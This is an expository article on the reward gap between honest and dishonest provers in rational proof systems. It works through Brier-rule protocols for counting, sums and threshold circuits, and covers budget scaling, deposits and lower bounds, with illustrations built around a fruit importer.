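# The reward gap between honest and dishonest provers in rational proof systems

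## What a reward gap is and how it is measured

A rational proof is a protocol for buying the answer to a hard question when the buyer cannot check it. The buyer, called the *verifier*, has little computing power, and the seller, called the *prover*, has a great deal. The prover reports an answer, and the verifier then tosses some coins and computes the payment by a rule that both sides know beforehand. Under a good rule, the true answer earns the prover more, on average over the coin tosses, than any false one. The *reward gap* is the least that a prover can expect to lose by reporting a wrong answer instead of following the honest strategy.

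Suppose a fruit importer receives 100 sealed crates and wants to know whether at least 50 contain spoiled fruit. She doesn't have time to open them all, so she hires an inspector to tell her how many are spoiled. She then opens one crate at random and pays him between 0 and 2 dollars, depending on his number and what she finds. She uses the Brier rule, which sets the payment for a stated probability based on its squared error. Under this rule, the inspector's *expected payment*, averaged over her choice of crate and any random choices he makes, is highest when he reports the true number. If 50 crates are spoiled and he says so, his expected payment is 1.50 dollars. If he says 49, she wrongly concludes that fewer than 50 are spoiled, and his expected payment is 1.4998 dollars.

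The *budget* is the most she can pay in one run, here 2 dollars. (If a rule also includes fines, the budget is the difference between the highest and lowest payments.) The reward gap of her scheme is 0.0002 dollars, which is the worst case over all possible deliveries. When 80 crates are spoiled, the inspector has to report 49 or fewer to mislead her, and he loses at least 19 cents by doing so. Deliveries right at the threshold set the gap because he loses the least by misleading her about those.

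### The model of Azar and Micali

In *Rational Proofs* (2012), Azar and Micali arrived at this model by changing one assumption of the interactive proof, a standard object of complexity theory since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a strong prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The verifier asks randomly chosen questions, then accepts or rejects. *Completeness* is the minimum probability that the verifier accepts a true claim when the prover is honest. *Soundness* is the maximum probability that any prover can get a false claim accepted. The customary values are 2/3 for completeness and 1/3 for soundness, and they hold for every input.

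The prover in that older model is either honest or malicious. Azar and Micali's prover is neither, and simply wants money. They call him Merlin and the verifier Arthur. Merlin and Arthur exchange messages about an input x, and Arthur's messages are random strings. Arthur then applies a reward function, one that he can compute in polynomial time, to the input and the record of the conversation, and pays Merlin the result, which lies between 0 and a fixed budget. In the one-round version Merlin sends a single message y, which he claims is the value f(x) of some function. Writing R for the reward and E for the average over Arthur's coins, Azar and Micali require that

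E[R(x, f(x))] > E[R(x, y)] for every y other than f(x).

Arthur never verifies that y is correct. He relies on Merlin being able to find the right answer and wanting to be paid as much as possible. This lets Arthur ask for very little from Merlin. In Azar and Micali's protocol for counting problems, Merlin sends only the answer, without a proof.

The reward gap is roughly analogous to the distance between completeness and soundness in an interactive proof. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018) make this comparison in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, but note that completeness and soundness are fixed thresholds for all inputs, while the reward gap compares an honest and a dishonest prover on the same input. Under the importer's payments, an honest inspector expects 1.50 dollars for a delivery that is half spoiled. An inspector who falsely reports one spoiled crate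 in a delivery with none expects 1.9998 dollars, instead of the 2 dollars he would expect for an honest report. Even the average payment over many runs is therefore poor evidence of honesty unless one knows what an honest report would have earned on that input.

### Why "strictly more" is too weak

Azar and Micali's inequality is strict but sets no minimum gap, so an advantage of a trillionth of a cent would satisfy it. That is enough in their model, which assumes that Merlin will do anything for any increase in his expected payment, but it may not be enough for a company or a person. Chen and her co-authors observe that in many of these protocols an honest prover may receive only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one, and that real service providers may not respond to so little. Economists call agents who do not always take the best available option boundedly rational, and a prover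 who ignores small losses is a simple example.

The effort of inspecting makes the problem worse. If an inspector reports "50" without opening a single crate, the importer's rule pays him exactly 1.50 dollars whichever crate she opens. An inspector who opens all 100 crates and reports truthfully can expect between 1.50 and 2 dollars. The work adds at most 50 cents to his expected pay, and next to nothing when about half the crates are spoiled, so a sensible inspector would report "50" without doing it.

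Azar (2014) makes the same argument for computation in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Super-Efficient Rational Proofs*. Suppose every step of an algorithm costs Merlin 1 dollar, and the algorithm takes n² steps on an input of length n. At n = 100, an honest answer costs him 10,000 dollars, while a default answer such as 0 costs him nothing and still earns some reward. Honesty pays only if the difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect answer exceeds the cost of computing the correct one. Azar concedes that the earlier rational proofs did badly by this measure, because lying lost Merlin only an exponentially small amount.

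### Negligible, noticeable and constant gaps

Since a protocol has to work for inputs of every length, what matters is how fast the gap shrinks as the input length n grows. For the comparison to make sense one first divides the gap by the budget, which gives the *normalised reward gap*. A normalised gap is *negligible* if it eventually falls below every inverse polynomial in n, that is, below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. It is *noticeable* if it stays at or above one over some fixed polynomial, and *constant* if it does not shrink at all. (A constant gap is also noticeable, but it is useful to keep the two words apart.)

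| Normalised gap | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4ⁿ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁶⁰³ | negligible |
| 1/n² | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | noticeable |
| 1/6 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | constant |

At n = 10, a verifier with a budget of a million dollars can make a lie cost the prover about 95 cents, even with the negligible gap. At n = 100, making a lie cost one cent would take a budget of more than 10⁵⁸ dollars, which no verifier has. With a gap of 1/n², it would take only 100 dollars at the same n.

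The importer's scheme belongs in the middle row. It is an instance of a protocol that Azar and Micali published in 2013 for deciding whether at least a given number of n bits equal 1. In *Fiat-Shamir Goes Rational*, Campanelli and Datta give the protocol's smallest penalty for a false count as 2/n². Payments run from 0 to 2, so the normalised gap is 1/n².

The 1/6 in the bottom row comes from an ordinary interactive proof. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) uses two provers who share the payment and cannot talk to each other during the protocol. They first announce "yes" or "no". If they say "no", the verifier pays 1/2 and stops. If they say "yes", the verifier runs an interactive proof of the claim with completeness 1 and soundness 1/3, and pays 1 if it accepts and 0 if it rejects. When the correct answer is "yes", honest provers earn 1 and lying provers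 earn 1/2, a loss of 1/2. When the correct answer is "no", honest provers earn 1/2 and lying provers earn at most 1/3 on average, a loss of at least 1/6. The guaranteed gap is the smaller loss, 1/6, which does not depend on n.

A fee of 1/2 for "no" is not the best choice. A fee of 2/3 would make both losses at least 1/3. In general, if the fee is t, the two guaranteed losses are completeness minus t and t minus soundness, so the best guarantee is half the distance between completeness and soundness. A proof system whose completeness and soundness are close together will therefore give only a small gap when a verifier converts it in this way.

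Chen and her co-authors use "utility gap" for what others call the "reward gap", and they state it as a reciprocal. A utility gap of u means that misleading provers lose at least 1/u on a budget of 1. A "polynomial utility gap" is therefore a loss of at least one over a polynomial, and a smaller utility gap is better because it means a larger loss.

They also use "negligible" in a narrower sense than cryptographers do. For them it means a loss of at least 1/2^(nᵏ) for some constant k. In the usual sense, a function such as 1/n^(log n) is negligible too, though it shrinks far more slowly. At n = 1,000, with the logarithm to base 2, it is about 10⁻³⁰. Every rational proof meets their definition, because a polynomial-time verifier can toss only polynomially many coins and write payments with only polynomially many digits, so two expected payments that differ at all must differ by at least some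 inverse exponential. Azar and Micali's bare strict inequality therefore implies a minimum difference, but one far too small to motivate anybody.

### Which departures have to cost the prover something

So far the gap has been the reward a prover loses by giving a wrong answer. But a prover can depart from the honest strategy in other ways, and researchers have disagreed about which of them the gap should cover. Suppose 80 of the importer's crates are spoiled and the inspector says 79. His number is false, but the importer still correctly concludes that at least 50 are spoiled. One question is whether a protocol should have to punish him for this.

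Under the definition that Azar and Micali adopted in 2013, any departure from the honest strategy must lower the prover's expected reward, even if the final answer is still correct. In the version in Azar's thesis, the expected loss must be more than 1,000 dollars, while the verifier's budget grows only polynomially with n. This requirement determines the prover's entire behaviour. It is stronger than Azar's own argument about computing costs needs, because that argument concerns only the difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers.

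This requirement appears to be too strong. Chen and colleagues report that even the 2013 protocol fails to satisfy it, and they credit the observation to Siyao Guo, Pavel Hubáček, Alon Rosen and Margarita Vald. Suppose, for example, that the prover can toss coins. To reach the required penalty, Azar multiplies all payments by 1,000n², so a count that is off by one costs the prover 2,000 dollars. A prover who counts honestly but adds one to the result one time in a thousand is not following the honest strategy, yet he expects to lose only 2 dollars. He can make the expected loss as small as he likes by adding one less often. No choice of payments fixes this, because a prover who deviates with probability ε can never expect to lose more than ε times the budget. Forbidding the prover to toss coins doesn't help much in a protocol with several rounds, because he can choose to deviate only after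 some very unlikely message from the verifier.

Guo and her co-authors proposed a narrower measure in 2014, and Campanelli and Datta trace the term "reward gap" to that work. The measure covers only provers who report a wrong value of f(x) with certainty. For each input length n, the gap is the smallest difference between the honest and dishonest expected payments, over all inputs of that length and all such provers. The inspector who says 79 counts as such a prover if the importer asks how many crates are spoiled, but not if she asks whether at least 50 are. The gap therefore depends on what one takes the answer to be. This seems right, because a prover need not lose payment for an error that the verifier does not care about.

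A protocol might deter a prover who is always wrong but do little about one who is occasionally wrong. For provers with limited computing power, Guo and her co-authors add a condition on occasional errors. If the chance of a wrong answer is noticeable (at least one over some polynomial), the expected loss must also be noticeable. The inspector who makes a mistake once in a thousand deliveries no longer breaks the definition, because the required loss can shrink along with his chance of error.

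Chen and colleagues look at one bit. In their protocols the provers' first message begins with an answer bit, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the verifier always adopts it as the final answer. Let u(s) be the expected payment under a best strategy s. A protocol has a utility gap of α(n) if, for every input of length n, every strategy s′ with the opposite answer bit satisfies

u(s) − u(s′) > 1/α(n).

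False statements later in the conversation may reduce the provers' reward very little if the answer bit is right. Strategies in this model are deterministic, so an answer bit is either right or wrong with certainty, and for a single prover and a yes-or-no question the definition agrees closely with Guo's measure for provers who always misreport.

Chen and her co-authors state that a protocol with their kind of gap also satisfies Guo's condition on provers who are only sometimes wrong, but that the converse does not hold. The first claim is easy to check when the gap is noticeable. A prover who tosses coins is a mixture of deterministic provers. Those who report the wrong bit each earn less than the best strategy by at least the gap, and those who report the right bit earn no more than the best strategy. A prover who errs with probability δ therefore loses at least δ times the gap. If he errs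 a tenth of the time and the gap is 1/n², he loses at least 1/(10n²), which is still noticeable.

The narrower definitions seem better for getting correct answers. They exclude only deviations that don't harm the verifier, and real protocols can meet them. Campanelli and Datta's more recent restatement also requires a loss only for provers who claim a false output.

### A gap means nothing without a budget

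Azar's penalty of 1,000 dollars and the importer's fiftieth of a cent come from the same protocol, with payments on different scales. With 100 crates, multiplying every payment by 1,000n² raises the gap from 0.0002 dollars to 2,000 dollars, but it also raises the budget from 2 dollars to 20 million. The gap is one ten-thousandth of the budget in both cases. To make a dishonest prover lose more without raising the budget, the verifier needs a better protocol.

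A figure for the gap is therefore uninformative unless the budget is also given. Chen and colleagues remark that a polynomial utility gap under a constant budget becomes a constant one if the budget may grow polynomially, so they keep the budget constant. Azar instead fixes the penalty at 1,000 dollars and lets the budget grow. He adds that one can raise the penalty by any further polynomial factor, enough to cover the prover's computing costs, and still have a polynomial budget. The two conventions describe the same protocols, so Chen and colleagues, in their 2018 paper, list all of the 2013 protocols as having a polynomial utility gap. Their own payment ranges also differ, from −1 to 1 in 2015 and from 0 to 1 in 2018, so the same stated loss is half as large relative to the budget in the earlier paper. This factor of two never moves a gap from one row of the table to another, but it matters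 when comparing two specific protocols.

Adding a flat amount to every payment shrinks the normalised gap, unlike multiplying every payment by the same factor. If the importer pays her inspector an extra 10 dollars whatever he reports, his loss from a false report stays at 0.0002 dollars while her largest payment rises to 12 dollars, so the normalised gap falls from 1/10,000 to 1/60,000. The flat fee may persuade him to take the job, but it doesn't increase his incentive to report honestly.

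Campanelli and Datta divide the loss by the honest prover's reward instead of the budget, and require the result to be at least one over a polynomial. This changes little for the importer, since honest inspectors expect at least 1.50 of the possible 2 dollars. The two ratios can differ greatly when a verifier pays large sums rarely. For example, a rule might pay an honest prover a million dollars with probability one in a million, and a dishonest prover the same sum with a probability one tenth lower. The honest prover then expects 1 dollar and the dishonest one 90 cents. The loss is 10 per cent of the honest prover's expected reward, but only one ten-millionth of the million-dollar budget, which the verifier must have ready in every run.

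## Counting satisfying assignments: an exponentially small gap

The importer's scheme has a normalised gap of 1/n² for n crates. Azar and Micali's 2012 protocol for counting problems works the same way, with the 2ⁿ assignments to n variables in place of the crates, so its gap is 1/4ⁿ.

The crates here are assignments of truth values to a logical formula. A formula with n variables, each true or false, has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and the verifier wants to know how many satisfy the formula, or make it true. Testing one assignment is quick, but at n = 100 a machine that tested 10¹⁸ assignments a second would need about 40,000 years to test them all. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula, and complexity theorists doubt that one exists. This problem is called #SAT. It belongs to #P, a large class of counting problems in which each solution is easy to check, such as counting the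 ways to colour a map with three colours. Azar and Micali show how to translate any #P problem into #SAT and translate the answer back, so a rational proof for #SAT gives one for every problem in #P.

### How the protocol works

The prover sends a single whole number y, his claim about how many assignments satisfy the formula. Dividing it by 2ⁿ gives the claimed fraction p. The verifier then tosses n coins to choose an assignment, tests it, and pays

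- 2 − 2(1 − p)² if the assignment satisfies the formula,
- 2 − 2p² if it does not.

This is the Brier rule plus 2. The form of the rule that Azar and Micali start from runs from −2 to 0, so they add 2 to spare the prover from paying for the privilege of answering. The addition doesn't change which report is best. (They write the payments as 2p − α + 1 and 2(1 − p) − α + 1, with α = p² + (1 − p)², which comes to the same thing. A later display in their proof lacks the factor 2 in front of the probability. This must be a misprint, since under that payment the prover would do best to report a fraction halfway between the truth and one half.)

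For example, 5 of the 8 possible assignments satisfy the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or x₃)". The prover's payments for some possible reports are as follows.

| Report | Payment if the test succeeds | Payment if it fails | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 5 (true) | 1.719 | 1.219 | 1.531 |
| 6 | 1.875 | 0.875 | 1.500 |
| 8 | 2.000 | 0.000 | 1.250 |

The prover lowers his average reward if he raises his report from 5 to 6. He gains 0.156 when the test succeeds, which happens with probability 5/8, but loses 0.344 when it fails.

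The verifier's work grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, and the verifier learns nothing from the prover except the count.

The prover must report its count before learning the test result, because otherwise it would report 2ⁿ or 0 and collect the full 2 every time. Morimae and Nishimura (2018), in *Rational proofs for quantum computing*, point out this danger in a similar protocol, where an ordinary computer buys answers from a quantum one. They also note that a dishonest verifier could misstate the test result to avoid paying. They propose that the verifier commit to the result cryptographically before the prover answers, although security then depends on the prover being unable to break the commitment.

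### What a lie costs

Let q be the true fraction. The test succeeds with probability q, so a prover who reports p expects

q(2 − 2(1 − p)²) + (1 − q)(2 − 2p²) = 2 − 2q + 4pq − 2p².

An honest prover reports p = q and expects 2q² − 2q + 2. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the loss from a lie:

2q² − 4pq + 2p² = 2(p − q)².

The smallest possible lie is a count that is off by one. It changes the reported fraction of satisfying assignments by 1/2ⁿ and lowers the prover's expected reward by 2/4ⁿ. Dividing by the budget of 2 gives a normalised gap of 1/4ⁿ.

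At n = 20 there are about a million assignments and the gap is 9.1 × 10⁻¹³. If the verifier's budget is a million dollars, the prover loses about a ten-thousandth of a cent by telling this lie. The verifier would need a budget of 11 billion dollars to raise that loss to one cent. At n = 100, even a prover whose count is wrong by a trillion loses only about 6 × 10⁻³⁷ of the budget.

The prover loses much more for a large lie, because the loss depends only on how far his fraction is off. If it is off by 0.1, he loses 0.02 out of 2, or 1% of the budget, whether n is 20 or 100. On a million-dollar budget, that is 10,000 dollars. But the loss is proportional to the square of the error, so an error of 0.0001 costs him only one cent. That error is a miscount of about 105 assignments at n = 20 and about 10²⁶ at n = 100.

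The protocol therefore gives a strong incentive to be roughly right and almost none to be exactly right. But the verifier can get a rough answer without help, since testing 185 random assignments is enough to estimate the fraction to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The prover can also sample. If he tests 10,000 random assignments and reports the fraction that satisfy the formula, his expected loss is at most 25 dollars on a million-dollar budget, so he would do the exact count only if it cost him less than that. A chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) studies an expert in a similar position, who must state the probability that a biased coin lands heads and can first flip it as often as he likes at a fixed cost per flip. Some payment rules lead him to flip more often than others do, which makes his forecasts more precise.

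In some protocols, the prover loses almost nothing even for a large lie. Morimae and Nishimura apply the Brier rule to the output probabilities of a quantum circuit, which their verifier can sample only through a classical simulation. Almost all runs of the simulation yield no information, and the verifier then pays the prover a flat 2. The prover's loss from a lie is the sum of the squared errors in his probabilities, divided by a number that doubles with every Hadamard gate (a basic quantum operation) in the circuit. With 50 such gates and a single output bit, an error of 0.1 in a probability costs him about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the budget.

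The gap shrinks further when the verifier asks a series of counting questions and the later ones depend on earlier answers. A prover might then lie about the first count to reach a better-paid second question. Azar and Micali prevent this by scaling down the later payments until their total is less than the smallest loss from a wrong first answer. If each payment ranges from 0 to 1 before this scaling, that loss is 1/4ⁿ. The second payment is then at most about 1/4ⁿ, so a second count that is wrong by one costs the prover about 1/16ⁿ, which is 8 × 10⁻²⁵ at n = 20.

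### The majority question

The verifier may only want to know whether at least half of the assignments satisfy the formula. Azar and Micali answer this question with the same protocol. The prover reports the count, and the verifier concludes "yes" if it is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹.

As with the importer's deliveries, the cases right at the threshold set the gap. Exactly half of all assignments satisfy the formula "x₁". One fewer satisfies "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃ or … or xₙ)", because this formula excludes the assignment in which only x₁ is true. The correct conclusion is "yes" for the first formula and "no" for the second, and in both cases a count that is wrong by one reverses it. The gap is still 1/4ⁿ. (Both formulas are easy to count, but a hard formula can lie just as close to the threshold.)

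A simpler payment rule gives a larger gap. In the first of Morimae and Nishimura's protocols, the prover sends only one bit, "yes" or "no". The verifier takes one yes-or-no sample and pays 1 if it matches the prover's bit and 0 otherwise. For the majority question, the expected payment is q for "yes" and 1 − q for "no", so a lie costs the difference. When the number of satisfying assignments is one more than half, the lie costs 2/2ⁿ. At n = 20 that is 1.91 dollars on a million-dollar budget, instead of a ten-thousandth of a cent. If exactly half the assignments satisfy the formula, both bits earn the same. A verifier who wants "yes" in that case has to pay slightly less for "no", which reduces the gap to about 1/2ⁿ.

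This is a big improvement, but 1/2ⁿ is still negligible. Morimae and Nishimura, who credit the result to Guo and her co-authors, explain why no one-bit protocol is likely to do much better. The verifier can compute the payment for either bit without the prover, so it could run the payment rule many times for each bit and see which earns more on average. If the gap were 1% of the budget, about 280,000 runs would identify the right bit with less than a one-in-a-million chance of error, and the verifier would not need a prover. A noticeable gap for the majority question would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for a problem that complexity theorists believe has none.

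The argument fails for longer messages, because the verifier cannot try exponentially many of them. Even so, Azar concludes in his thesis that, under standard complexity assumptions, one-message protocols for counting problems need an exponential budget.

### Whether another payment rule would do better

Many rules besides the Brier rule reward honest probabilities, and perhaps another would give a larger gap for the count. Any comparison between them has to keep the budget fixed, as *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) also notes for a related problem.

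The best-known alternative is the logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability the prover gave the observed result. Azar and Micali (2012) observe in *The Query Complexity of Scoring Rules* that this rule has no lower limit, and a prover who gave the observed result probability 0 would owe an infinite amount. The verifier could avoid this by forbidding the reports 0 and 2ⁿ. Payments would then span about 0.69n, but a count that is off by one near the middle would still reduce the expected payment by only about 2/4ⁿ. At n = 20, the normalised gap is about seven times smaller than under the Brier rule.

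No rule that relies on one yes-or-no test can beat the Brier rule. The proof below is not taken from any of the papers named so far, so it includes every step.

Let N = 2ⁿ, so the possible reports are the N + 1 fractions 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. For any payment rule with budget B, let S₁(p) be the payment for report p if the test succeeds, S₀(p) the payment if it fails, and D(p) = S₁(p) − S₀(p). When the true fraction is q, a prover who reports p expects a payment of S₀(p) + qD(p).

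Now take two neighbouring fractions, p and r = p + 1/N. There are two ways to confuse them.

- If the truth is p and the prover reports r, he loses [S₀(p) + pD(p)] − [S₀(r) + pD(r)].
- If the truth is r and the prover reports p, he loses [S₀(r) + rD(r)] − [S₀(p) + rD(p)].

When one adds the two losses, the S₀ terms cancel and what remains is

(r − p)(D(r) − D(p)) = (1/N)(D(r) − D(p)).

There are N pairs of neighbours, and so 2N losses. The changes in D over all the pairs add up to D(1) − D(0). Since any two payments differ by at most B, D lies between −B and B, so this total is at most 2B. The 2N losses therefore sum to at most 2B/N, and their average is at most B/N². At least one loss is no larger than the average, so under every rule there is a lie that reduces the prover's reward by at most B/N².

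The Brier rule reaches this limit because its D(p) equals 4p − 2, which rises from −2 to 2 in equal steps and so divides the incentive evenly among the pairs. Its budget is 2, and every lie between neighbours loses the prover exactly 2/N². It is the only rule that reaches the limit, apart from changes of scale and added constants, because doing so requires all 2N losses to be equal, and this condition determines every payment.

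One of the two factors of 1/N arises because neighbouring fractions differ by only 1/N in their chance of success on a single test. The other arises because the rule has to separate N pairs of neighbours with one budget. The one-bit rule for the majority question has to separate only the pair at the threshold, so it avoids the second factor and has a gap of about 1/N. The bound depends only on the number of possible counts, so the gap is noticeable when the verifier counts over a short list instead of 2ⁿ assignments.

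Other rules can be better for other design goals. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) studies which rule best rewards an expert for acquiring information when the average payment is capped, rather than each individual payment. If the designer knows exactly what the expert might learn, the best rule for a single quantity is V-shaped, meaning that an honest expert's expected payment forms a V when plotted against his belief. The one-bit rule has the same shape, since an honest prover expects the larger of q and 1 − q. When the designer has only partial knowledge, the paper proves that the quadratic (Brier) rule is uniquely optimal in one general setting.

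### What more tests change

The verifier can also test k random assignments, compute the Brier payment for each, and pay the average. Every report has the same expected payment as before, so the gap is still 1/4ⁿ, but the variance of the payment falls by a factor of k. In the example with 5 satisfying assignments out of 8, an honest prover's payment has a standard deviation of 0.24 with one test and 0.024 with 100.

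The small gap makes no difference in Azar and Micali's model, because their prover cares only about his expected payment. It does matter to a prover who dislikes risk and to a model that has to learn from sampled payments. A risk-averse prover moves his report towards one half, because a report of exactly one half always earns 1.50. The gap is too small to outweigh even a mild dislike of risk. Suppose he values a random payment at its mean minus one twentieth of its variance, and 5/8 of the assignments satisfy a formula with 20 variables. His best report is then about 11,000 assignments too low with one test and about 120 too low with 100 tests.

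If the verifier knows how risk-averse the prover is, it can instead adjust the payments so that honesty is again his best choice. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) derives the best such payment rules when payments must stay between 0 and 1.

A verifier could pay according to the whole pattern of k test results instead of their average, but the benefit is limited. Each test distinguishes two neighbouring fractions with an advantage of at most 1/N, so k tests together do so with an advantage of at most k/N. By the same argument as before, for at least one of the two fractions, a prover who reports the other instead loses at most Bk/N. At n = 100, with a billion tests, that lie would cost the prover at most about 8 × 10⁻²² of the budget under any payment rule.

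## Adding up a list of numbers: a polynomially small gap and the budget it needs

The counting protocol has such a small gap because a formula has 2ⁿ assignments. If the verifier instead wants the total of a list of n numbers, the smallest lie costs the prover an inverse polynomial share of the budget. The verifier could add up the list itself in n steps, but with a prover it reads only one entry.

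### The protocol for a sum

In 2016, Guo and her co-authors published a protocol for adding up a list of n whole numbers between 0 and M − 1. The prover reports a total y. The verifier picks one entry x at random and tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability x/M. It then pays the prover by the Brier rule, as if he had stated y/(nM) as the probability of heads.

Suppose the fruit importer wants to know how many pieces are spoiled in total, and each of her 100 crates holds 99 pieces, so M is 100. If she opens a crate with 30 spoiled pieces, her coin lands heads with probability 30/100. Averaged over the crates, the probability of heads is the true total divided by 10,000, so the inspector does best by reporting the true total. If his total is off by one, his stated probability is off by 1/10,000, and he loses twice the square of that, or 0.00000002 dollars out of 2. In general,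 the smallest lie costs him 2/(nM)² dollars, and the normalised gap is 1/(nM)².

For a list of bits, M is 2 and the gap is 1/(4n²), a quarter of the gap in the importer's original scheme. The gap is smaller because the coin lands heads only half the time when the entry is 1. Setting the probability of heads to x/(M − 1) would restore the gap to 1/n².

The gap is noticeable only if M is at most polynomial in n. For 1,000 numbers of 64 bits each, it is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is no more useful than the gap for counting assignments.

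Guo and her co-authors also add up elements of finite fields, which many cryptographic protocols use. The simplest finite fields consist of the numbers 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with addition that wraps around at p like the hours on a clock. The wrapped total y doesn't determine the probability of heads, so the prover also sends the ordinary total s. The verifier pays nothing if s and y are inconsistent, and otherwise pays for s as before, with M = p. A prover who misreports y must also misreport s to keep the two consistent, so the gap is 1/(np)².

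We can write each element of a field with pᵐ elements as a row of m numbers modulo p and add the rows place by place. The prover sends a total for each place, and the verifier picks one place at random and pays for that total. A prover who lies about one place loses money only when the verifier picks it, so the gap is 1/(m(np)²). For n = 1,000 elements of the field of size 2⁶⁴, the gap is about 4 × 10⁻⁹.

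The same idea works for ordinary whole numbers. The prover can report how many entries have a 1 in each of the 64 binary places, and the verifier can work out the total from these counts. This raises the gap from 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁹, and the only drawback is a longer message.

Guo and her co-authors use their protocol for sums inside larger protocols. An interactive proof first reduces a long computation to one question about the input, and the verifier then uses a rational proof to get the answer. The verifier pays nothing if the interactive part fails. Suppose the interactive part has completeness 1 and soundness s. If a prover makes a false claim but answers the final question truthfully, he passes with probability at most s. Otherwise he has to lie about the final answer or go unpaid. The combined protocol therefore keeps at least a 1 − s fraction of the rational proof's reward gap,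 or two thirds of it when s is 1/3.

### What a penalty of one dollar costs

For a list of 1,000 bits under the importer's original payment rule, the normalised gap is one in a million, so the verifier needs a budget of $1 million to make the smallest lie cost the prover $1.

The verifier also spends most of this budget. An honest prover's expected reward is always at least three quarters of it, so the verifier pays him at least 750,000 dollars on average to make a small lie cost him 1 dollar.

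A deposit can reduce this expense. Suppose the prover hands over a nonrefundable 750,000 dollars at the start, and the verifier then pays him as before. An honest prover now expects a net gain of between 0 and 250,000 dollars. His incentive to be honest is the same, because he gives up the deposit whatever he reports. The normalised gap is also the same, because the highest and lowest net payments are still a million dollars apart. Chen and colleagues use this equivalence in reverse when they note that a verifier can add the same amount to every payment so that none is negative.

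But the deposit exposes an honest prover to large losses. If 900 of the bits are 1 and he says so, he receives 990,000 dollars when the verifier reads a 1 and 190,000 dollars when it reads a 0. One time in ten, he loses 560,000 dollars despite telling the truth. His expected gain is 160,000 dollars, but a prover who dislikes risk may still refuse, and many provers don't have 750,000 dollars to put down. Campanelli and Datta list the lack of collateral as an advantage of rational proofs, but with this payment rule, the verifier has to pay the prover a lot more if there is no deposit.

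### Asking for partial totals

The verifier needs a much smaller budget if it asks more questions. Campanelli, Ganesh and Gennaro, in *How to Make Rational Arguments Practical and Extractable* (2024), build on a 2015 protocol that checks a computation one step at a time. The protocol is easy to apply to a list of, say, 1,024 numbers.

The prover first announces the total. The verifier asks for the totals of the two halves of the list, checks that they add up to the announced total, and picks one half at random. It then repeats this with the chosen half, and so on. After nine random choices only two numbers remain, and the verifier reads both. It pays a fixed sum if every check succeeds and nothing otherwise.

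If the announced total is false, at least one of the two half-totals that add up to it must be false too. The verifier picks a false one with probability at least 1/2 each time, so it catches a lie with probability at least 1/2⁹, or 1/512. A payment of 512 dollars is therefore enough to make every lie cost at least 1 dollar on average. The size of the numbers makes no difference. The one-message protocol, by comparison, needs a budget of more than a million dollars for a list of 1,024 bits.

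A deposit also works better here, because an honest prover never fails a check. He can put down 512 dollars and be certain of getting it back, so the verifier only has to pay him for his work. But the two parties must exchange messages nine more times.

No protocol in which the verifier reads only two of the 1,024 entries can have a larger gap. The reason is similar to Campanelli and colleagues' argument that ordinary interactive proofs cannot work with a verifier that reads only part of its input. Their example is deciding whether the number of 1s in a list is odd. Changing one bit changes the answer, but a verifier that reads few bits will probably miss the change.

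Take two lists of bits that differ in one entry, and so have different totals. On either list, the prover can lie by acting as an honest prover would on the other. For the same behavior, the verifier's payments can differ between the lists only if it reads the entry where they differ. The prover's losses from the two lies therefore add up to at most the budget times p + q, where p and q are the probabilities that the verifier reads this entry under the two honest strategies. If the verifier reads k of the n entries, p and q are each at most k/n on average over all lists and entries. So for some pair of lists, one of the two lies costs the prover at most k/n of the budget.

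With k = 2 and n = 1,024, this limit is 1/512, exactly the gap that partial totals achieve. To get a constant gap for a sum, a verifier has to read a constant fraction of the list. Chen and colleagues observe more generally that good gaps are difficult to get when the verifier can't read the whole input, and that all existing protocols with very fast verifiers had only polynomially small gaps.

### Super-efficient proofs for threshold circuits

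Azar and Micali's 2013 paper and Azar's thesis cover verifiers this fast. Both define a rational proof as super-efficient if the verifier's running time grows only in proportion to log n. The importer's scheme nearly qualifies. Choosing one of 1,000 entries takes about ten coin tosses, and the payment involves numbers only about ten binary digits long, but squaring these numbers takes slightly more than log n steps.

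Azar avoids the squaring with an additional random draw. If the prover states the fraction p, the verifier draws a bit that is 1 with probability p. It then pays twice the probability the prover gave to the entry it read, minus the probability the prover gave to the drawn bit, plus 1. On average this equals the Brier payment, so a lie reduces the prover's expected payment by as much as before. But individual payments now range from 0 to almost 3, instead of 0 to 2, which lowers the normalised gap by about a third.

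A *threshold gate* outputs 1 if at least a given number of its inputs are 1. The importer's check for whether at least 50 of 100 crates are spoiled is an example. A threshold circuit feeds the outputs of such gates into further gates. Even with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, these circuits can divide whole numbers and multiply long lists of them. The verifier must be able to quickly look up which wires enter a gate, but it never has to evaluate the circuit.

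Suppose the importer has 100 warehouses with 100 crates each. She calls a warehouse bad if at least 50 of its crates are spoiled, and wants to know whether at least 50 warehouses are bad. Her question is a circuit with two layers. The inspector first tells her how many warehouses are bad. She then picks a warehouse at random, asks him how many of its crates are spoiled, and opens one of them. She pays him for both numbers by the Brier rule. The payment for the second number depends on the crate she opens, but the payment for the first depends on whether the warehouse is bad, which she can judge only from his answer.

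This gives him a reason to lie. Suppose he has truthfully reported 60 bad warehouses, and she picks one with 49 spoiled crates. If he says 49, the warehouse counts as good and his first payment is 1.28 dollars. If he says 50, it counts as bad and the payment rises to 1.68 dollars. Lying gains him 40 cents and costs him only 0.0002 dollars.

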